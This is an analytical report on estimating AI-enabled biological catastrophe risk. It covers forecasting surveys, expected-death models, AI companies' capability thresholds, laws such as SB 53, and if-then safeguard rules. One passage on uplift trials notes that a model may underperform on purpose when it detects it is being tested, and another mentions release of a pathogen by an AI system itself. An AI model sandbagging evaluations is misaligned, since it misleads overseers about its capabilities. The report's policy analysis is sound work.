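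Estimating how often attacks occur is a separate problem. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasters disagreed about whether to count only successful biological attacks or also failed attempts, suspected attacks and cases where someone would have used a biological weapon if they could have obtained one. Most counted only events that met the question's cut-off, which gave a historical rate of zero for attacks with 100,000 deaths. Zero is clearly too low as a forecast, but it doesn't show how much higher the true rate is.

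The tournament's forecasters thought the past was an imperfect guide even to natural pandemics, because travel, land use and medicine have changed. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics occurred when an existing disease reached a population with no immunity. Because the world is now closely connected, a disaster on that scale would need a disease that is new to everyone.

### Surveys with different cut-offs

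We can't tell from history how likely a large deliberate epidemic is, so researchers have asked people to estimate the chance. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

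The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year. This rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI system could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The experts therefore underestimated AI's progress on the test, but we can't infer from this whether their estimate of its effect on epidemics was too high or too low.

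Neither figure is the chance of a ten-times-COVID event. The lowest version of that threshold, 70 million deaths, is 700 times the survey's cut-off. If the 1.5 per cent figure is right and death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the chance of passing 70 million deaths is about 1 in 1,800 a year. With an exponent of 1, it is about 1 in 47,000, and with 1.5 it is about 1 in 1.2 million. Experts who gave the same answer to the survey question could therefore differ by a factor of about 700 on the chance of the larger event if they assumed different exponents.

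#### The 2022 tournament

The earlier tournament had 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 14 experts in biological risk. Its questions covered events of several sizes, including attacks that kill at least 1,000 or 100,000 people, pandemics that kill more than 1 per cent or at least 10 per cent of humanity, and human extinction.

The 1 per cent question is the closest to the ten-times-COVID threshold, because 1 per cent of today's population is 83 million people, slightly more than ten times the reported COVID-19 deaths. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill that share of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 10.25 per cent. For a pathogen that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity, the medians were 0.8 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for biorisk experts.

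These answers imply exponents of about 0.7 for the superforecasters and 0.5 for the experts. Both are close to the historical fits, but the pattern doesn't continue to extinction. The superforecasters' estimate fell far more steeply, from 0.8 to 0.01 per cent, while the experts' fell only from 3 to 1 per cent. A single exponent can't describe the superforecasters' views, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from their answer about one size of event to a much larger one.

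The experts' forecasts are also hard to reconcile at lower thresholds. They expected 3.4 attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, but their median forecast for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths was zero. The same group gave more than a 10 per cent chance to an engineered pathogen killing over 80 million people. That forecast covers a longer period, which explains part of the gap, and an engineered pathogen could also escape by accident, without an attack. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or that experts may have been thinking of causes the questions left out, such as release by an AI system itself.

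The tournament included few biorisk experts, and only seven completed the final survey about the 10 per cent cut-off. It also predates today's AI systems. Its 1 per cent question covers events of nearly the right size, but the definition also requires AI to have played a role, and genetic engineering need not involve AI.

#### The MIT FutureTech survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The experts answered in three anonymous rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome in the five years to late 2030 if current practices continued.

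The survey defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. An event could therefore qualify on financial losses alone, and 100 billion dollars is less than 1 per cent of the output the world lost to COVID-19. The survey also grouped biological weapons with other weapons and cyberattacks, so its results include no separate probability for biological weapons.

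Saeri and colleagues warn that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to quantify. They also describe the percentages as beliefs, not frequencies checked against events. The survey was designed to rank AI risks and is useful for that. But even an exact percentage for biological weapons would not give the chance of 70 million deaths, because nobody could tell how much of it came from deaths and how much from financial loss.

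| Survey | Event | Cut-off | Period | Median or average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic | More than 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Williams, on the 2022 tournament | Engineered pathogen | More than 1% of humanity | By 2100 | 4% (superforecasters), 10.25% (biorisk experts) |
| Williams, on the 2022 tournament | Engineered pathogen | At least 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 0.8% (superforecasters), 3% (biorisk experts) |
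| Saeri and colleagues | Harm from each of 24 AI risks | 1 million deaths, 100 billion dollars or comparable harm | Five years | Above 10% for 18 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Any AI-driven harm | 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars | By 2050 | 62% (experts) |

The surveys also cover different periods, which makes their percentages even harder to compare. A constant risk of 1.5 per cent a year adds up to about 7 per cent over five years and 68 per cent over seventy-five. Ranking the surveys by their percentages would therefore be a poor way to tell which group was most worried.

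### Expected deaths instead of a cut-off

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates expected annual deaths rather than setting a minimum death toll. This is the same product of probability and toll that Walsh used. Righetti's estimate covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause deliberately, so it excludes attacks by states and attacks with agents that don't spread between people.

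He breaks the risk into six factors: the number of people with relevant training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would try in a given year, the share the authorities would stop, the chance that an outbreak would spread widely, and the number of deaths if it did. For each, he draws on past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and an earlier forecasting survey.

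Without further help from AI, he puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year and expected deaths at 2,000 a year. If AI systems substantially improve novices' laboratory skills and attack planning, and nobody adds new safeguards, he estimates that the chance rises to about 1 per cent a year and expected deaths to 14,000 a year, with a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000. If AI also helped people identify dangerous viruses, expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year.

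Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 2,000 expected deaths a year at first and 8,000 with the more capable AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviewers had not seen Righetti's model and reasoning. His report is also not fully independent of the 2025 survey, because he co-wrote that study and its lead author, Bridget Williams, helped run his review.

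Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic that takes off would kill 2.5 million people, with a 90 per cent range of 100,000 to 10 million. Almost all the epidemics in his model are therefore far below the ten-times-COVID threshold. If death tolls follow a log-normal distribution with that range, only about one epidemic in 800 would kill more than 70 million people. If the chance of an epidemic taking off is 1 per cent a year, the annual chance of one that deadly is roughly 1 in 80,000.

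Under these assumptions, epidemics above 70 million deaths account for about 5 per cent of expected deaths. If tolls above 100,000 instead follow Cirillo and Taleb's exponent of 0.62 and are capped at today's population, that share rises to about 91 per cent, and the average toll per epidemic rises from 2.5 million to 19 million. Nobody has measured the exponent for deliberate epidemics, so it is unclear whether a ten-times-COVID threshold captures most of the expected harm or hardly any of it.

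### Weighing the two approaches

Measuring risk in expected deaths has the practical advantage of counting every reduction. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent. If these measures reduced the frequency of epidemics of every size by the same proportion, they would prevent about two-thirds of expected deaths. An analyst who counted only events with more than 70 million deaths would leave out the smaller epidemics these measures prevented.

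Officials can also compare expected deaths with the cost of a safeguard, but they must first put a value on a life. Righetti treats 12,000 additional expected deaths a year as equivalent to about $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues used a scale that places $100 billion at the same level as a million deaths, so the two valuations of a death differ by a factor of more than 80.

A steady loss and a rare disaster can have the same average annual toll. A disease that kills 14,000 people every year has about the same expected toll as a 1 in 16,000 annual chance of 221 million deaths. A health service can plan for the steady loss but might collapse in the disaster. Cirillo and Taleb consider it a serious mistake to compare epidemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, whose yearly totals are fairly predictable, and an expected annual toll encourages that comparison.

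Taleb argues that, when the exponent is below 1, nobody should base decisions about pandemic risk on an average or any other single estimate unless there is a real reason to think the case is different. Righetti's figures avoid an infinite average because he assumes a limited range of tolls. His central results are also medians from a simulation. Because the range is so lopsided, from 1,200 to 305,000, the mean would be several times the median of 14,000.

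Using a cut-off avoids the infinite average but requires estimating the probability of an event that may never have happened. Decades without such an event would be likely whether the true chance is 1 in 1,800 or 1 in 47,000 a year, so forecasters can't learn much from their mistakes. Righetti also notes that experts have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism even when they used similar models.

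Forecasters can get most of the benefits of both approaches by estimating the annual chance of exceeding several death tolls, such as 100,000, 1 million, 7 million, 70 million and 220 million. Their estimates show how quickly they think the risk falls as the death toll rises. Analysts can also use these estimates to calculate expected deaths, as long as they state the highest toll the calculation allows. Forecasters should give separate estimates for AI-enabled events, because a forecast for all human-caused epidemics includes some that would have happened without AI.

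## From a level of harm to a rule for AI models

A developer has to decide whether to release an AI model before anyone knows what people will do with it. No test of a model measures deaths, so the developer has to work backwards from the threshold of 220 million deaths to something it can test, then decide which safeguards each result requires.

### From a death toll to a test result

A developer that wants to avoid contributing to an event ten times as bad as COVID-19 needs to choose a scenario and a type of actor. At this level, the scenario almost has to involve a disease that spreads between people. The actor could be, for example, a beginner working alone, a trained team or a government programme. The choice of actor largely determines what the developer tests, because a beginner needs explanations of things a trained virologist already knows. That choice is also mostly guesswork, since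 nobody has carried out an attack on this scale. A developer that plans for beginners may miss a model that mainly helps experts, and RAND's accident scenario has no attacker.

Next, the developer has to infer what help would matter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a hypothetical attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Some stages depend mainly on information, others on materials or on skills learned in a laboratory. The chance of completing the attack is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

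Suppose, as a simplified case, that the chance of success is 50 per cent for planning and 10 per cent for each of two practical stages. The overall chance is then 0.5 per cent. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double this to 1 per cent, but further help with planning could not raise it any more. Doubling the chance at one practical stage would also raise the overall chance to 1 per cent, and further improvement at that stage could still raise it fivefold. Help with practical stages therefore matters more as models improve. But Anterola and colleagues overstate this when they write that gains at the information stages would leave the overall chance unchanged. That is true only if people already succeed at those stages without AI.

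Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also make an attack look harder than it is, because a stage may have more than one route. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that experts still disagree about how far such alternatives exist.

Tests of AI models measure knowledge and performance on set tasks. On a widely used test of practical virology, the best models score about 52 per cent and experts about 22 per cent. Nobody has worked out how many points on this test correspond to a given rise in the chance of an attack. The laboratory trial of novices also found much less benefit from using AI than written tests suggest.

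Anthropic has run trials that compare people's work with and without a model. With Claude Opus 4, participants' scores on written laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high as without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. Evaluators then judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues, who report these results, point out that the samples were small and the differences may be noise. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

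The last step is to specify which safeguards a result requires. Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous biological requests, but filters work only where a company runs them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in their use.

A developer can also add safeguards without concluding that its model has crossed a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, although it had judged the model below its upper biological threshold. This is a reasonable way to deal with a doubtful test result, but it also blocks ordinary questions from biologists.

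### What the companies have written

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic used similar figures in 2023 to define a catastrophe in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing the worst risks. Seven thousand deaths would fit both definitions but is only a ten-thousandth of the lowest version of the ten-times-COVID threshold.

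The companies use capability thresholds for biology, most of which also refer to harm. Google DeepMind has published only one capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

| Level | Who receives the help | What the model must be able to do | Harm mentioned in the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Give meaningful help in creating known threats | None |
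| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Enable a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the technical work unaided | None |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Give uplift that adds to expected harm in reference scenarios | "Severe scale" |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them obtain and use known kinds of weapon | "Catastrophic damages" |
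| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |

Google DeepMind's level is closest to a harm threshold. Read strictly, it requires estimating expected harm, and therefore how many people would attempt an attack. OpenAI can test a model against its own levels without those estimates, but a model might reach its High level without adding much expected harm, for example if hardly anyone wanted to misuse it.

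The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's High level compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's CB-2 compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The same test could therefore show more uplift by OpenAI's measure than by Anthropic's.

Vague wording is common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

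### How Anthropic moved its upper threshold

Until May 2026, CB-2 covered models that could significantly help teams that had expert support obtain and use weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic didn't specify how many times worse than COVID-19 the damage had to be. Ten times would be a natural reading of "far beyond", but three times might also qualify.

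Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a different threshold, which a model crosses if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The weapons need only have the potential for consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model, this team could complete work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

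Anthropic's revision lowered the harm required to cross the threshold from far more than COVID-19 to about the same as COVID-19, but raised the help required from significant assistance to replacing an expert. The lower harm level alone would make the rule stricter, but a model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work without replacing any of its members could have crossed the old threshold and may not cross the new one.

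Anthropic had good reason to revise the old wording, which it acknowledged in April 2026 already covered "many models" if read literally. A threshold that many models have passed doesn't help decide which new one needs extra protection. Anthropic (2026) said the May revision was an attempt "to better track the threat model of concern".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that AI replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about leaving out other routes to a novel weapon. He also expects companies to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If they do, it is hard to interpret a finding that a model is below the threshold without knowing which version the company applied.

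### Recent judgements on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic first treated a model as having crossed CB-1 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under that assumption as a precaution. In April 2026, the company still found it hard to be confident whether a given model met the CB-1 description. OpenAI, also as a precaution, treated GPT-5 as High in 2025 without definitive evidence, and did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's uplift level.

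Anthropic has not said that any of the models discussed here crosses the CB-2 threshold. When it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Its CB-2 judgement was less clear in its June system card, *Claude Fable 5*, where it also wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That resembles the wording of the old CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic had replaced two weeks earlier.

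In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In its summary, Anthropic said its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 offered limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, and did not use the CB-1 and CB-2 terms for that model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reaches the same two judgements, with some uncertainty about CB-2. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations run by people. Such studies may be more realistic than automated tests, but they are slower to repeat. The latest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May 2026, several models earlier.

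All these judgements concern what a model could help someone do. A judgement of "not CB-2" is not a prediction that the model would contribute to fewer than a given number of deaths, or an estimate of the probability of a pandemic.

### Why the lower levels are easier to align

Anterola and colleagues want companies to use the same minimum standard and measure it the same way, so that outsiders can compare and audit their decisions. They illustrate the problem with a cybersecurity example. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold.

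To compare wordings, they first match each threshold to a scenario with a particular actor and kind of weapon. Like Walsh, they then compare expected harm with and without AI, calculating it as *N* × *P* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* the harm from each success. Finally, they multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service and less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and it may be more than 1 for a model that anyone can download.

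At the lower level, all three companies' descriptions fit one scenario fairly well, in which a person with limited expertise or resources seeks a known kind of weapon. Anterola and colleagues call this agreement "only textual" because the companies could still run different tests and set different pass marks.

Of the upper levels, CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, while OpenAI's Critical level can also apply to a model that does the work with no human help. Google DeepMind has published no equivalent, and OpenAI has not published a specific test for Critical. Existing evaluations concentrate on novices, so there is less evidence about how much a model helps experts. Anterola and colleagues based their comparison on the April version of Anthropic's policy, which had the "far beyond" wording, so the revised CB-2 needs a new comparison.

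The method doesn't produce a usable biological threshold even at the lower level. For cybercrime, researchers can check estimates against records of attacks and losses. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that *N*, *P* and *H* all have to come from expert judgement, and nobody can check the result against outcomes. There is also no single existing biological test that covers the whole process, is accepted across companies and still leaves room for models to score higher.

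Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a computer would combine thousands of possible values in simulations. Safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of the results passed a preset ratio, such as a doubling of the chance of success, meaning that at least one simulation in ten showed an increase that large. The gains would also have to come from the stages where attackers now struggle most. This method would show the uncertainty in the estimates, but its results would still depend on the experts' guesses.

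### Legal cut-offs

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets a much lower level. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

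New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended act uses the same thresholds as California's law, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than 1 billion dollars in damage.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets no minimum death toll for what it calls systemic risks. Its description of biological risk covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes lowering barriers and increasing the possible impact. Companies that sign the code set their own measurable risk tiers. A single death can be enough to make an incident reportable under the code.

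| Rule | Minimum harm | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over 1 billion dollars in property damage | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same | Similar duties, from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | None for systemic risk; one death for a serious-incident report | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |

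The events at the start of this account would fall on different sides of SB 53's cut-off if an AI model had given expert-level help. The Sverdlovsk anthrax release killed at least 64 people, enough to meet the cut-off, although lawyers might argue over whether an accident at a weapons laboratory counts as releasing a weapon. The anthrax letters killed or infected 22 people, too few to meet it. They caused more than 1 billion dollars in total damage, but a court would have to decide how much of that was property damage.

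One company may use several of these levels at once. In its current policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and says it addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. But in a June legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a legal definition in line with SB 53's. What the company means by "catastrophic" therefore depends on which document uses the word.

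### Why a duty can start at 50 deaths

The harm thresholds in the laws and the ten-times-COVID threshold differ by a factor of more than a million, but they serve different purposes. A government planning for famine thinks about millions of people, while a restaurant has to follow hygiene rules that prevent a few cases of food poisoning, even though its mistakes could not cause a famine.

The right threshold also depends on the cost of the duty. A developer can publish its safety procedures and report an incident for roughly the same cost whether the possible toll is 50 or 50 million. Building national stockpiles or planning how to keep power stations running is expensive, and a government has more reason to do so for events that would overwhelm ordinary services. The fictional pandemic in NTI's 2025 exercise killed 60 million people and raised questions of international cooperation that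 a local poisoning would not.

A low legal threshold also lets regulators learn from smaller failures. If a model helped cause 60 deaths, investigators could find out which safeguard had failed, and other companies could fix theirs. A law that applied only above 70 million deaths would give regulators no such chance to learn, and after a disaster that large there might be no functioning court or solvent company left to deal with the consequences.

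SB 53's threshold is easier to reach than the companies' upper levels, but the consequences of reaching it are fairly mild. The law is mainly about transparency, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and doesn't ban every model that passes a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues warn that a safeguard rule aimed at mass-casualty attacks would take effect too late to prevent many of the smaller attacks the law covers. They intend their proposed standard to complement the legal one.

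### If–then rules

Participants in the 2025 workshop RAND held with NTI in Paris recommended if–then thresholds, which don't require estimating a death toll each time. For example, a developer might promise that if a model matches experts on a laboratory-planning test, the developer will restrict biological requests before releasing it.

The main advantage of tying safeguards to test results is speed. AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test years before most forecasters expected. A safeguard tied to that test would have taken effect at once, without anyone first having to agree on how likely a pandemic had become. Setting the rule in advance also makes it harder for a company to lower its standards when a profitable release is near.

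But the indicator has to predict something that matters. The best models already outscore experts on the virology test, and models have reached the ceiling on some tests of biological planning, so those results can no longer distinguish between new models. A rule based on either would now apply to nearly every leading model, whether or not that model could help anyone through the practical stages. The workshop also called for safe substitute environments for testing possible misuse, which could provide better indicators than written exams.

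Stelling and colleagues describe a fuller version of the if–then rule, which pairs each risk indicator with a required level of protection. For example, if a model reaches a certain score, its filters might have to block a set share of attempts to bypass them. The developer should use a model of the risk to explain why that protection is sufficient, because a measurable rule can still protect against the wrong thing. The developer should also leave a safety margin, and pause if it cannot provide the required protection.

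The promised response can also change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's first policy tied required protections to capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. The current policy recommends protections for the whole industry, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet all of them regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be right, but an if–then rule gives the public less assurance when the response depends on other companies.

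For an event as large as ten times COVID-19, some version of an if–then rule is still the most practical choice, because developers need to act before the harm occurs. They could use several indicators, monitoring a model more closely after early warnings and withholding it only on stronger evidence. Workshop participants also wanted researchers, policymakers and civil society to help update safeguards, which would make it easier to replace a test that is no longer informative.

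### One model under two thresholds

Suppose a model clearly helps beginners carry out a small toxin attack but only slightly helps expert teams work on transmissible diseases. Its developer estimates the yearly chance of two events, with and without the model. The figures below are invented.

| | Small toxin attack | Ten-times-COVID pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 220 million |
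| Chance per year without the model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance per year with the model | 1.5 in 100 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| Added chance per year | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1 million |
| Average added deaths per year | 0.5 | 220 |

Under a threshold of 50 deaths, both events count. The developer would test beginners as well as experts, find the help with toxins, and probably conclude that an added risk of 1 in 200 a year justifies stronger filters. Under the ten-times-COVID threshold, the developer could ignore toxins. If it added safeguards only when a model at least doubled the chance of a qualifying event, it would add none for this model, which raises the chance of a pandemic by only 10 per cent.

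Yet that small rise accounts for almost all the added deaths. The high threshold leads the developer to consider the more harmful event, but the test for adding safeguards misses the danger because it measures relative uplift. A rule based on average added deaths would detect the danger.

But the developer couldn't be confident in the figure of 220 deaths, because no realistic trial could detect a 10 per cent rise in such a rare event. The toxin result is much easier to test, and that evidence alone gives the developer good reason to add filters. If those filters also block the questions that matter for transmissible diseases, they reduce the larger risk without anyone having to estimate it precisely.
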